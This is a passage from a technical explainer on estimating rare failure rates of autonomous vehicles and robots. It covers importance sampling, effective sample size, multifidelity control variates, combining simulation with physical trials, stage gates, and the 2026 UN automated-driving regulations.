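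Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide how often the most threatening vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre. The training penalises crashes with large weights, because large weights make the estimate unstable. In nearly every time step, which lasts a tenth of a second, nothing the other cars do could lead to a crash, and those steps only add noise to the training. The team deleted them and joined up the rest, which makes the learning "dense". In the 400-metre, two-lane simulation, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

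The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The baseline is always the same car in simulated traffic that behaves naturally.

| Test | Natural traffic | Learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
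| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln car drove around a track while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The speed-ups are larger because the team switched to simplified models of how other drivers behave. The more realistic models would have required about 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. The track results therefore estimate the crash rate in simplified traffic, so the speed-up of roughly 2,000 better represents the method's performance.

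The counts also exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores, but a developer can spread that computation over several versions. When the team tested a second driving model in the same learned traffic without retraining, the speed-up was still about 1,000-fold.

For the 400-metre highway, they checked the result against 234 million tests in natural traffic. Cars crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests in the learned traffic and in 1.6 of every 10 million in the natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the estimates, as did the mix of crash types and severities. Few testers can run enough tests for such a check, and without one an estimate can look precise but be badly wrong.

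### Failures that the proposal misses

In the sensor example, suppose the car also crashes when the error is below −4.265, so the true failure probability is two in 100,000. A proposal centred on +4.265 still satisfies the support condition, because a bell curve never reaches zero, but it draws an error below −4.265 only about once in $10^{17}$ runs. After 480 runs, the tester gets an estimate of about one in 100,000 with a 10% standard error, which is half the true probability.

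The estimate is still unbiased in theory. With enough repetitions, one of those near-impossible runs would turn up with a weight of at least 700 billion and bring the average up to the right value, but in practice nobody will ever see one.

Repeating the whole procedure doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) tested a standard version of the cross-entropy method on a mathematical problem with three separate failure regions. In the hardest case, the average of 50 repetitions was 24% away from the true value because the method kept missing the third region. The repetitions gave similar wrong answers, varying by only 7%. Allowing the proposal six components instead of three raised the average error to 31%.

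Gao and Karniadakis's own method starts with a heavy-tailed proposal, which draws extreme values more often, then narrows it over successive rounds and deletes unneeded components. Its average was 8% from the true value, with a spread of 15%. The worse method had a smaller spread, so a tester who compared only the spreads would have chosen it.

Training the proposal can make the omission worse. When Feng and colleagues trained their traffic only on runs from the current proposal, the estimated crash rate was too low. If such a proposal stops sampling a manoeuvre, its runs never include the crashes that manoeuvre would cause. Training can even steer the proposal away from crashes with large weights, since avoiding them makes the estimate look more stable. The team therefore collected training data with a fixed policy that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance throughout.

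A related problem is that the search can collapse onto one type of failure. Suppose the cross-entropy method fits a single bell curve to the two-sided sensor problem. If slightly more of the worst runs in the first batch happen to have positive errors than negative ones, the curve's centre moves to the right. The second batch then contains even fewer negative errors, and after another round there may be none left to fit. A driving system can fail in several different ways, and *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* lists this among the main challenges of modelling its failures.

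Proposals with several components can reduce this risk. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts such a mixture level by level and reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Testers can also start one component at each group of failures found by the failure search, but this doesn't cover groups the search missed.

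### Large weights and the effective sample size

An estimate can also depend on one or two runs. As a precaution, testers can draw some runs, say 10%, from the exposure distribution itself, which caps every weight at 10. In the two-sided example, 48 of the 480 runs would then come from the exposure distribution, with about a 1-in-2,000 chance of including a negative error large enough to cause a crash. That crash would have a weight of almost 10 and push the estimate to about 2%, 1,000 times too high. Otherwise, the estimate would still miss half the risk. Finding the missing region reliably would still take millions of runs.

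Testers check for uneven weights with the *effective sample size*:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the sums cover only the failing runs, because passes contribute nothing to the estimate. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is simply the number of failures. If 999 failures have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, it falls from 1,000 to about 4. It also gives the error bar directly, since the squared relative standard error is approximately

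$$\frac{1}{\text{ESS}} - \frac{1}{N}.$$

The 480 runs of the original sensor example contain about 240 crashes, with an effective sample size of about 83. In Feng and colleagues' 400-metre highway test, 91,000 runs in the learned traffic would contain about 290 crashes but give the same precision as about 30 crashes in natural traffic. This is why the number of tests fell by a factor of only 2,100 even though crashes became 20,000 times as common.

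A low effective sample size is a clear sign of a problem, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is sound, because the formula uses only the runs that the tester has drawn. In the two-sided example, it would be about 83, the same as in the one-sided example, even though half the failures are missing. It would fall to about 1 if the tester drew a crash with a weight of 10, but it would not reveal the problem before then. A high failure rate under the proposal is no better as a check. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, warns that an estimator can collapse even when the proposal produces many more failures.

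*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual error bar is an approximation for large samples. Such guarantees normally require a known limit on the size of the weights, so a tester has to establish that limit before relying on the guarantee.

### Too many random inputs

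In a simulated drive, random events occur at every time step, and the weight of the whole run is a product:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $x_t$ is what the environment does next. Suppose that the proposal slightly alters 100 steps that have no effect on the crash, and that each adds an independent factor with a relative variance of 10%. Together they multiply the number of runs needed by about $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000. Small, pointless changes can therefore cancel the whole benefit of importance sampling.

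Feng and colleagues avoid this by leaving most steps unchanged. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* instead trains a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the current situation. In one test, a controller balances an upright pendulum. The network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it found falls on both sides. The pendulum never fell in 200 plain Monte Carlo runs.

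Diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, can also handle many inputs. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) tested one on problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, and its samples matched the true distribution of failures more closely than samples from the other methods tested. However, importance weights require $q(x)$, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so these models are better for showing which failures are typical than for measuring how often failures occur.

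Learning a proposal can take more runs than the estimate itself, which is also a constraint when the simulator is slow. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast statistical approximation of the simulator to guide the proposal. A fast simulator can guide the proposal for a slow one in the same way.

### Checking the estimate

Testers who can't run 234 million plain simulations can still check a proposal on milder failures. If plain Monte Carlo can measure near misses that occur once in 1,000 runs, the weighted estimate should give the same rate. At O'Kelly and colleagues' 0.19 threshold, the weighted estimate was 1,080 per million and the long plain run gave 1,330, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The proposal, which they had tuned for a stricter threshold, may have undersampled some of the milder cases. A clear mismatch is a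 good reason to distrust the estimate for the rarest crashes. A match doesn't guarantee that estimate is right, because those crashes may have different causes.

The check also can't detect an error in the exposure distribution, since both estimates use it.

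## Combining cheap runs, costly runs and physical trials in one estimate

If a tester pools 100,000 runs of a cheap simulator with 1,000 runs of a costly one, the estimated failure rate will mostly reflect the cheap simulator, whose failure rate differs from the costly one's. Using only the cheap simulator has the same drawback. According to *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026), replacing the costly simulator with the cheap one can reduce variance but introduces bias, which extra runs don't remove.

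A *control variate* avoids this problem. It is a quantity that takes few resources to measure and is correlated with the one the tester wants, so it shows whether a small sample happened to be unusually easy or hard.

### Correcting a few costly runs with many cheap ones

In the earlier example of 1,000 paired runs, 5% failed in the costly simulator and 2% in the cheap one. Suppose the team runs another 99,000 scenarios in the cheap simulator only, and its failure rate over all 100,000 comes to 2.6%. The 1,000 paired scenarios were then a little easier than average, at least for the cheap simulator, so the 5% is probably a little low as well. How far to raise it depends on how closely costly failures follow cheap ones. The best multiplier here is 0.46, and the corrected estimate is

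$$5\% + 0.46 \times (2.6\% - 2.0\%) \approx 5.3\%.$$

In general, let $Y$ be the result in the costly simulator and $C$ the result in the cheap one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The team runs $n$ scenarios in both simulators and $m$ in the cheap one altogether. With bars for averages, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \bar Y_n + \alpha\,(\bar C_m - \bar C_n).$$

Both terms in the bracket estimate the cheap simulator's failure rate, so their difference is zero on average. The combined estimate therefore equals the costly simulator's failure rate on average, however inaccurate the cheap simulator is, provided the team fixes $\alpha$ beforehand or estimates it from separate runs. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger prove this for any number of cheap models in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*.

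A bad cheap simulator still costs precision. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $C$, and $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_C$ are their standard deviations, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} + \Big(\frac1n - \frac1m\Big)\big(\alpha^2\sigma_C^2 - 2\alpha\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_C\big).$$

The value of $\alpha$ that makes this smallest is $\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_C$, and substituting it gives

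$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \sigma_Y^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{m}\right].$$

Cheap runs can remove at most a share $\rho^2$ of the variance, and only costly runs can reduce the rest. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.29 and $\rho^2$ about 0.09. The 99,000 extra cheap runs therefore lower the standard error only from 0.69 to 0.66 percentage points, and another million would hardly change it.

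### How to split the budget

Let a costly run cost 1 and a cheap run cost $w$, so that a budget $B$ pays for $n + wm = B$. At the best split, one more unit of budget reduces the variance equally whichever simulator gets it:

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{n^2} = \frac{\rho^2}{w\,m^2} \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{w(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

Putting this back into the variance and dividing by $\sigma_Y^2/B$, the variance from spending everything on costly runs, gives

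$$\frac{\text{variance with both simulators}}{\text{variance with the costly one only}} = \left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{w}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the correlation between cheap and costly runs is 0.9 and a cheap run costs a hundredth as much as a costly one. The best split is then about 21 cheap runs per costly run, which reduces the variance 3.6-fold for the same budget. A budget worth 1,000 costly runs would cover about 830 costly runs and 17,000 cheap ones, and the combined estimate would be as precise as one from 3,600 costly runs.

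With the paired example's correlation of 0.29 and the same costs, the best split is 3 cheap runs per costly run, and the variance falls by only about 3%. If a cheap run costs a third as much as a costly one, the rule gives half a cheap run per costly run. This split is impossible because every costly run needs a cheap partner, so the team should spend the whole budget on the costly simulator.

The first two result columns below assume that a cheap run costs a hundredth as much as a costly one. The last column gives the highest cost at which cheap runs are still worth using.

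| Correlation | Cheap runs per costly run | Variance, compared with costly runs only | Highest worthwhile price of a cheap run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 3 | 97% | 1/45 of a costly run |
| 0.5 | 6 | 84% | 1/14 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 61% | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 28% | 2/5 |
| 0.99 | 70 | 6% | 3/4 |

Many real pairs of simulators fail this test. The cheap simulators in the SimFusion experiments ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the costly ones. At those speeds, they would need a correlation of at least 0.8 to 0.96. The actual correlation was far lower, since only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators and over a fifth failed in just one. This makes the cheap simulators close to useless as control variates, but they are still useful for debugging because they more than doubled the number of failures found in a search.

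The correlation that counts is between the verdicts. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that two models can produce similar raw outputs and still disagree about which inputs fail. When failures are rare in both simulators, the correlation has a simple approximation:

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{share of costly failures the cheap simulator catches} \times \text{share of its alarms that are real}}.$$

A cheap simulator that catches 90% of failures has a correlation of about 0.9 if 90% of its alarms are real, but only 0.3 if 10% are.

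Testers don't know $\rho$ in advance, so they have to estimate it from a pilot set of paired runs. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) notes that the resulting split between cheap and costly runs isn't exactly optimal, but has still reduced costs by orders of magnitude in several engineering applications. The paper also cites useful cheap models with correlations as low as 0.38. By the formula, a single model with that correlation can reduce the variance by at most about 14%, so it is worth using only if it is very cheap. The pilot is a serious obstacle when failures are rare, because it may contain no failures and therefore give no estimate of $\rho$.

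### Using more than two simulators

The rule extends to a whole portfolio. Number the costly simulator 0 and the cheaper ones 1 to $L$, in order of falling correlation $\rho_\ell$ with the costly one, and let $w_\ell$ be the price of a run. With $w_0 = \rho_0 = 1$ and $\rho_{L+1} = 0$, the variance ratio is

$$\left(\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\sqrt{w_\ell\,(\rho_\ell^2 - \rho_{\ell+1}^2)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the costly simulator renders full camera images. A second simulator costs a tenth as much and has a correlation of 0.95 with it. A simple motion model costs a thousandth as much and has a correlation of 0.7. Adding the second simulator reduces the variance to 38% of its value with the costly simulator alone, adding the motion model instead reduces it to 54%, and adding both reduces it to 29%. The best plan with all three spends 58% of the budget on the costly simulator, 38% on the second one and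 4% on the motion model, which is enough to run the motion model 71 times for every costly run.

The motion model is worth including because it takes so little computation, even though the second simulator is much more accurate. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) concludes more generally that the contribution of such a model depends on the other models in use. The models must also meet a condition on computation and correlations, and a simulator that is inaccurate and needs a lot of computation fails it. Peherstorfer and colleagues give a procedure for deciding which models to drop.

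They report savings of up to 10,000-fold on two engineering problems, a bending plate and a chemical reactor. By the formula, a saving that large requires a correlation above 0.99995. Approximations to a well-understood equation can reach that, but the correlation is far lower between two driving simulators that give different results in a fifth of their scenarios.

Even a good control variate does little to offset the rarity of failures. If the failure probability is one in 100,000, plain Monte Carlo needs 10 million costly runs, and a 3.6-fold saving still leaves computation equivalent to 2.8 million.

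### Letting the cheap simulator choose where to look

*Multifidelity importance sampling* deals with rarity directly. The cheap simulator designs the proposal distribution, and the costly simulator does the measuring:

1. Run the cheap simulator many times and collect the scenarios that fail.
2. Fit a proposal distribution to them, usually a mixture of several bell curves.
3. Draw new scenarios from the proposal and run them in the costly simulator.
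4. Count a failure only if the costly simulator shows one, and multiply it by its importance weight.

The cheap simulator affects only which scenarios the costly simulator runs, so the estimate is right on average for the costly simulator as long as the proposal meets the support condition.

The sensor example from the last section shows how inaccurate the cheap simulator can be and still supply a good proposal. In the costly simulator, the car crashes when the sensor error exceeds 4.265, which happens once in 100,000 runs. Suppose the cheap simulator shows a crash whenever the error exceeds 3. Its failure rate is then 135 times too high to use as an estimate. But the average error in its crashes is 3.28, and a bell curve centred there is a good proposal. Measuring the true rate to within 10% then takes about 960 costly runs, twice as many as with a proposal centred exactly on the threshold.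 Fitting the curve also requires 100,000 cheap runs, which produce about 135 crashes and take as much computing time as another 1,000 costly runs.

In *Multifidelity Importance Sampling* (2016), Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over importance sampling that uses only the costly model.

If a cheap simulator doesn't model glare on a lens, using it as a control variate wastes money and reduces precision, but doesn't bias the estimate, because the costly runs still come from the exposure distribution. In multifidelity importance sampling, the same omission shifts the costly runs away from glare. The estimate then comes out too low with a small error bar, as in the two-sided sensor example.

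Chaudhuri and Willcox recommend control variates when the cheap model is accurate across all inputs, and importance sampling when a small region of inputs dominates the result. They also describe hybrids that first concentrate the runs in that region, then use the cheap model's results to reduce the remaining variance.

### Choosing each run for its value

With both methods so far, testers fix the plan before the first run. With a third, they choose the next scenario and simulator after every batch. They fit a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* to the results. The model predicts the safety score of any scenario and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Testers then choose the run that should reduce uncertainty the most per unit of cost.

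*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* describes Waymo's version, Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS). The team tested it on 44,911 *run segments*, short pieces of logged driving, from a public Waymo dataset that includes 32 simulated continuations (*rollouts*) of each segment. Each segment's score was the 25th percentile of the lowest times to collision in its 32 rollouts. The team set the failure threshold at 0.43 so that exactly 1% of segments, about 449, counted as failures.

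A neural network condenses the opening moment of each segment, including the road layout and the positions of other road users, into 12 numbers. The Gaussian process assumes that segments with similar numbers have similar scores. From its predictions it gives each segment $x$ a probability of failing, $\pi(x)$, and the uncertainty about that segment's verdict is

$$h(x) = \pi(x)\,\big(1-\pi(x)\big).$$

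$h$ is 0.25 for a segment with a 50% chance of failing and 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. BAMS calculates how much a run would lower the average of $h$ over all segments, then divides by the run's cost. Runs on segments that resemble many others score well because each reduces uncertainty about whether several segments will fail.

A costly run uses all 32 rollouts. A cheap run uses only 5 rollouts from the same simulator, so its result is noisier, but it has 5/32 of the cost. If a cheap run removes half as much uncertainty as a costly one, it removes 3.2 times as much per unit of cost. The paper suggests that a separate second simulator could use traffic that doesn't react, or a simplified copy of the driving software, but the experiment doesn't test either.

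BAMS starts with random runs that use as much compute as 20 high-fidelity runs, then chooses two batches that each use as much as 15. The fitted Gaussian process then ranks all the segments. Importance sampling draws about 2,250 segments for high-fidelity runs, favouring those with a high $\pi(x)$, and reweights the results. Errors in the Gaussian process therefore make the final estimate less precise without biasing it.

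The table shows the share of the 449 failures that this last step found (the recall) and the relative variance of the estimated rate, which is the square of its relative standard error.

| Method | Recall | Relative variance | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 0.51 | 0.0085 | 9% |
| BAMS with full-price runs only | 0.39 | 0.0097 | 10% |
| Both price levels, runs chosen at random | 0.46 | 0.0143 | 12% |
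| Cross-entropy method | 0.10 | 0.044 | 21% |
| Importance sampling guided by predicted difficulty | 0.05 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Monte Carlo | 0.05 | 0.135 | 37% |

BAMS found ten times as many failures as Monte Carlo or difficulty-based importance sampling, and its variance was 16 times lower than Monte Carlo's and 6 times lower than importance sampling's. The 16-fold figure overstates the gain over plain random sampling. The paper's Monte Carlo baseline drew segments according to random scores, and the uneven weights probably account for its extra variance. A plain random draw of 2,250 segments would contain about 22 failures, which by the usual formula gives a relative variance of about 0.044, about 5 times that of BAMS.

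Most of that gain comes from the Gaussian process and the choice of runs. Adding the cheap simulator raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51, but the small drop in variance is within the experiment's noise. The cross-entropy method did poorly because it concentrated on some of the failures and missed the others.

A failure rate of 1% is also far from rare. The team needed failures in the dataset to calculate recall, and if only one segment in 100,000 failed, the 44,911 segments would probably contain none. The method requires a continuous score, so it can't work with pass or fail labels alone.

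Gong and colleagues applied a similar rule to cut-ins described by two numbers, the gap and how fast it was changing. Their car followed a standard formula for keeping its distance. The costly simulator updated the formula every 0.2 seconds, while the cheap ones updated it less often and needed proportionally less computation. They counted a run as an accident if the gap fell below 3 metres. The table shows how much computation, measured in costly runs, it took to get within 10% of the true accident rate in at least 70% of repetitions.

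| Cheap version's time step | Price of a cheap run | Error in the cheap version's own accident rate | Cost to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (costly runs only) | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1/2.5 | 8% too low | 42 |
| 1 second | 1/5 | 19% too low | 38 |
| 2 seconds | 1/10 | 25% too low | 39 |
| 5 seconds | 1/25 | 217% too high | more than 60 |

The first three cheap versions halved the cost, and the accuracy of their own accident rates made little difference. The crudest version was misleading because it showed crashes in a whole region of harmless cut-ins. Gong and colleagues had also started that experiment with 200 cheap runs, so the statistical model began with errors that costly runs then had to correct. The rule did account for how little these runs were worth, choosing about 4 of them per costly run, compared with about 8 of the 2-second runs, even though the crudest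 runs cost less than half as much.

Unlike BAMS, this method takes the final accident rate directly from the statistical model, without using reweighted costly runs to correct it. That works for a smooth problem with two inputs and a known answer, but in a problem with hundreds of inputs, an error in the model would carry over uncorrected into the estimated accident rate.

### Physical trials as the top level

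So far, "unbiased" has meant that an estimate matches the costly simulator's result on average. Testers can estimate how a robot or car behaves in reality by putting physical trials at the top of the portfolio and treating every simulator as a cheap level. Many testers do this with *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few trusted measurements with a large number of predictions. Scientists have used it to classify galaxies, for example, with a small set of human labels and a large set of computer-generated ones.

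Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms under the name SureSim. Let $Y_i$ be the result of a physical trial and $f(X_i)$ the simulated result for the same set-up. With $n$ physical trials and $N$ further simulations, the basic estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j)}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)}_{\text{rectifier}}.$$

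Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 2,000 simulations. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 55% in simulation. The simulator understates the success rate by 15 points in these trials, so adding 15 points to the original 60% gives an estimated real success rate of 75%.

This is the control variate estimate with $\alpha$ set to 1. Fixing $\alpha$ is simple, but simulation then helps only if the differences $Y_i - f(X_i)$ vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results have the same variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

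Badithela and colleagues bought about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A robot arm tried to pick up each object and put it down, with partial credit for a grasp. The researchers matched each physical position with 20 simulated ones within a 2-centimetre square and averaged the results, which makes the simulated score less sensitive to luck.

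*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a control variate with the best $\alpha$ for a car and a four-legged robot. For the car, the team rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and compared how close the real and simulated cars came to other vehicles at intersections.

| System and measure | Paired physical tests | Correlation | Physical tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, single-task policy | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
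| Robot arm, π0 policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Robot arm, π0 policy, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Car, nearest distance at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% (138 tests do the work of 807) |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

The savings follow the correlation closely, and the two π0 rows show how easily the correlation can weaken. Both rows used the same robot, policy and simulator, but leaving out the one difficult position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict and eliminated the saving.

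More simulation doesn't compensate for a weak correlation. For π0 with four positions, the error bar stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations, because the 60 physical trials determine how precisely the team knows the rectifier. To shrink it further, the team can improve the simulator or run more physical trials.

Some teams instead train a small model to predict real results from simulated ones. For the four-legged robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6% because training used a quarter of the paired trials.

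*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this cost by training the translator on other data, such as tests of earlier software versions or drives in another country. These data don't need to be paired with anything, and errors in them don't bias the estimate, because the method corrects the translator's predictions with tests of the current system. In the best case, which used a detailed simulation in place of real driving, 5,000 results from five older versions of a driving policy helped cut the variance for the sixth by 38%. The method also helped with a real robot arm stacking blocks, using 100 physical trials and 5,000 simulated ones of a different policy.

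Choosing physical trials more carefully may save more. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents a method that chooses the camera angle, table height and object position for each real trial, with a limit of 100 trials. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator is least reliable. But unless the tester reweights these trials, the rectifier measures the simulator's error in the chosen situations rather than its average error in use.

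### When the physical trials contain no failures

These studies measure average performance, and most of their outcomes are common. When failures are rare, the standard formulas can understate the uncertainty. Suppose a team runs 300 physical trials of a car, and the car passes all of them and all the paired simulations. Every difference $Y_i - f(X_i)$ is then zero, so the rectifier and its estimated variance are zero too. The formula returns the simulated failure rate with an error bar that reflects only the number of simulations. If the simulated rate is one in 100,000, the result looks like a precise measurement of the real failure rate.

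By the more realistic $3/n$ rule, after 300 pairs without a disagreement, the simulator could still be missing a real failure in up to 1% of runs, a thousand times the rate the team wants to confirm. Showing that it misses failures in at most one in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 physical trials, as many as the team would need without a simulator.

The method for calculating the error bar therefore matters a great deal. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of trials and assume only that the score lies between known limits. They criticise the usual control variate interval, which depends on an estimated variance. In a test with two simulators, one standing in for reality, that interval contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

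Physical trials are still very useful for studying milder outcomes, such as how close the car came to others in the 138 intersection drives. A developer can use close passes as evidence about crashes if the same faults cause both. But the correlation of 0.995 doesn't apply to the crashes themselves. Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of simulation and found a correlation of 0.79 for one continuous measure of position error. In another set of scenarios, the correlation was 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second. They list tail risks as a subject for future work.

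The trials also have to be a fair sample of real use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that test drivers tend to seek out interesting or dangerous situations. A test track includes only the situations its operators set up. If a team draws its track tests from the same catalogue as its simulations, the rectifier corrects the simulator's physics but not any error in the exposure distribution.

### Errors that every simulator shares

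Without physical trials, no combination of simulators can remove an error that all of them share. Suppose every simulator lets the car brake at 6 metres per second squared, but the real car manages only 4 on wet roads. In the cut-in from the section on scenarios, the closing speed is 6 metres per second, so the car needs a gap of 10 metres on a wet road instead of 8.5. A cut-in at 9 metres would therefore pass in every simulator but end in a crash on a wet road.

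If the simulators share a wrong assumption about braking on a wet road, they can all give the same wrong result when another car cuts in. Because their results are highly correlated, the allocation rule moves more of the budget to the cheapest simulator, and the error bar shrinks around the wrong estimate. A few braking tests on a wet track would reveal the mistake without waiting for a crash, since they measure the faulty assumption directly.

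## Deciding when a vehicle or robot may move to the next stage

Developers turn estimates into decisions with *stage gates*, which specify the evidence needed before a system may move to a more realistic or riskier stage. A self-driving car typically goes through five stages, although companies differ in the details and often run several stages at once.

| Stage | Evidence that opens the gate | What the stage can reveal | What sends the system back |
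|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A list of scenarios and a definition of failure | Bad decisions, across millions of situations | Any failure that engineers need to repair |
| Closed track | A simulated failure rate below the target | Real braking, sensor noise and delays | Results that differ from the simulation by more than its stated error |
| Supervised road driving | Track results that match the simulation, and trained safety drivers | Situations nobody listed, and how often they occur | Safety drivers preventing more crashes than the forecast allows |
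| Limited driverless service | Few crashes that only the safety driver prevented, and a reliable way to stop safely | How the car copes with nobody to take over | A serious crash that a careful driver would have avoided, or too many milder events |
| Wider service | A driverless record that fits the forecast, and new tests for each new city or type of weather | Rare failures and the rate of serious injuries | The same failure recurring across the fleet, such as not stopping for school buses |

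A warehouse robot can go through similar stages, from simulation to a fenced-off cell and then to a working aisle with a supervisor at the stop button.

According to guidance from the University of York, some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary because simulation is less suited to showing that a car copes with unknown causes of failure.

In supervised driving, the safety driver prevents some crashes, so the crash count measures the car and driver together. To judge the car alone, developers can replay each takeover in a simulator without the driver's intervention. Suppose drivers take over 40 times in a million miles, and 3 of the replays end in a crash. If the simulator wrongly shows no crash in a tenth of the other 37, the car alone would have crashed nearly 7 times. The decision to remove the safety driver therefore still depends partly on the simulator's accuracy.

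The next stage is small so that a wrong forecast does limited harm. Suppose a developer expects 2 crashes per million miles, but the true rate is 20. If each car drives 100 miles a day, 5,000 cars would have about ten crashes a day, while 50 cars would have one about every ten days, which leaves time to notice the problem and stop the test.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 sets rules for approving vehicles before sale, the system used in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UNECE, twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained.

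Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it should take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

The global regulation applies only where a country writes it into national law. China has published a mandatory standard that covers new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the regulation, though it may influence American regulators (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

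Both regulations require a *safety management system*, a set of company procedures that covers a vehicle's whole life and is regularly audited by independent parties. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, then present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in its operating domain. Each vehicle must have a data recorder, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after release and report dangerous events.

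Simulation results count only if the simulator is credible. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, lists what the draft required manufacturers to document. The right-hand column below applies his list to a hypothetical simulator of motorway cut-ins.

| What the manufacturer must document | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Daylight cut-ins on dry roads |
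| Limitations | No glare on camera lenses |
| Assumptions | The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared |
| Sources of uncertainty | How the other driver behaves after cutting in |
| Numerical error estimates | The smallest gap is accurate to within half a metre |
| Validation results, with discrepancies explained | The real car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet track, because the tyre model assumes a dry surface |

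The draft set no minimum fidelity but required the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk. A simulation error of half a metre may be acceptable for a cut-in at 20 metres, but not for one at 9 metres, where the car in the earlier braking example had half a metre to spare.

According to the passages quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors judge whether the tests are suitable evidence in terms of "coverage, consistency, and relevance", and whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. The tests must cover normal driving, situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults such as a failed sensor. They must also cover the edges of the operating domain and beyond. Manufacturers choose their own coverage measures and targets, but must explain them.

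The standard requires three kinds of testing, including road testing. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, therefore goes too far when it also says that miles driven are not evidence under the standard.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may run their own tests, choosing scenarios based on the manufacturer's claims, including some outside the operating domain. They may use a simulator for scenarios that fall within its documented scope. These tests are a useful check on a manufacturer that has tuned its car to its own test list, but a few extra tests can't confirm a failure rate of one in 100,000.

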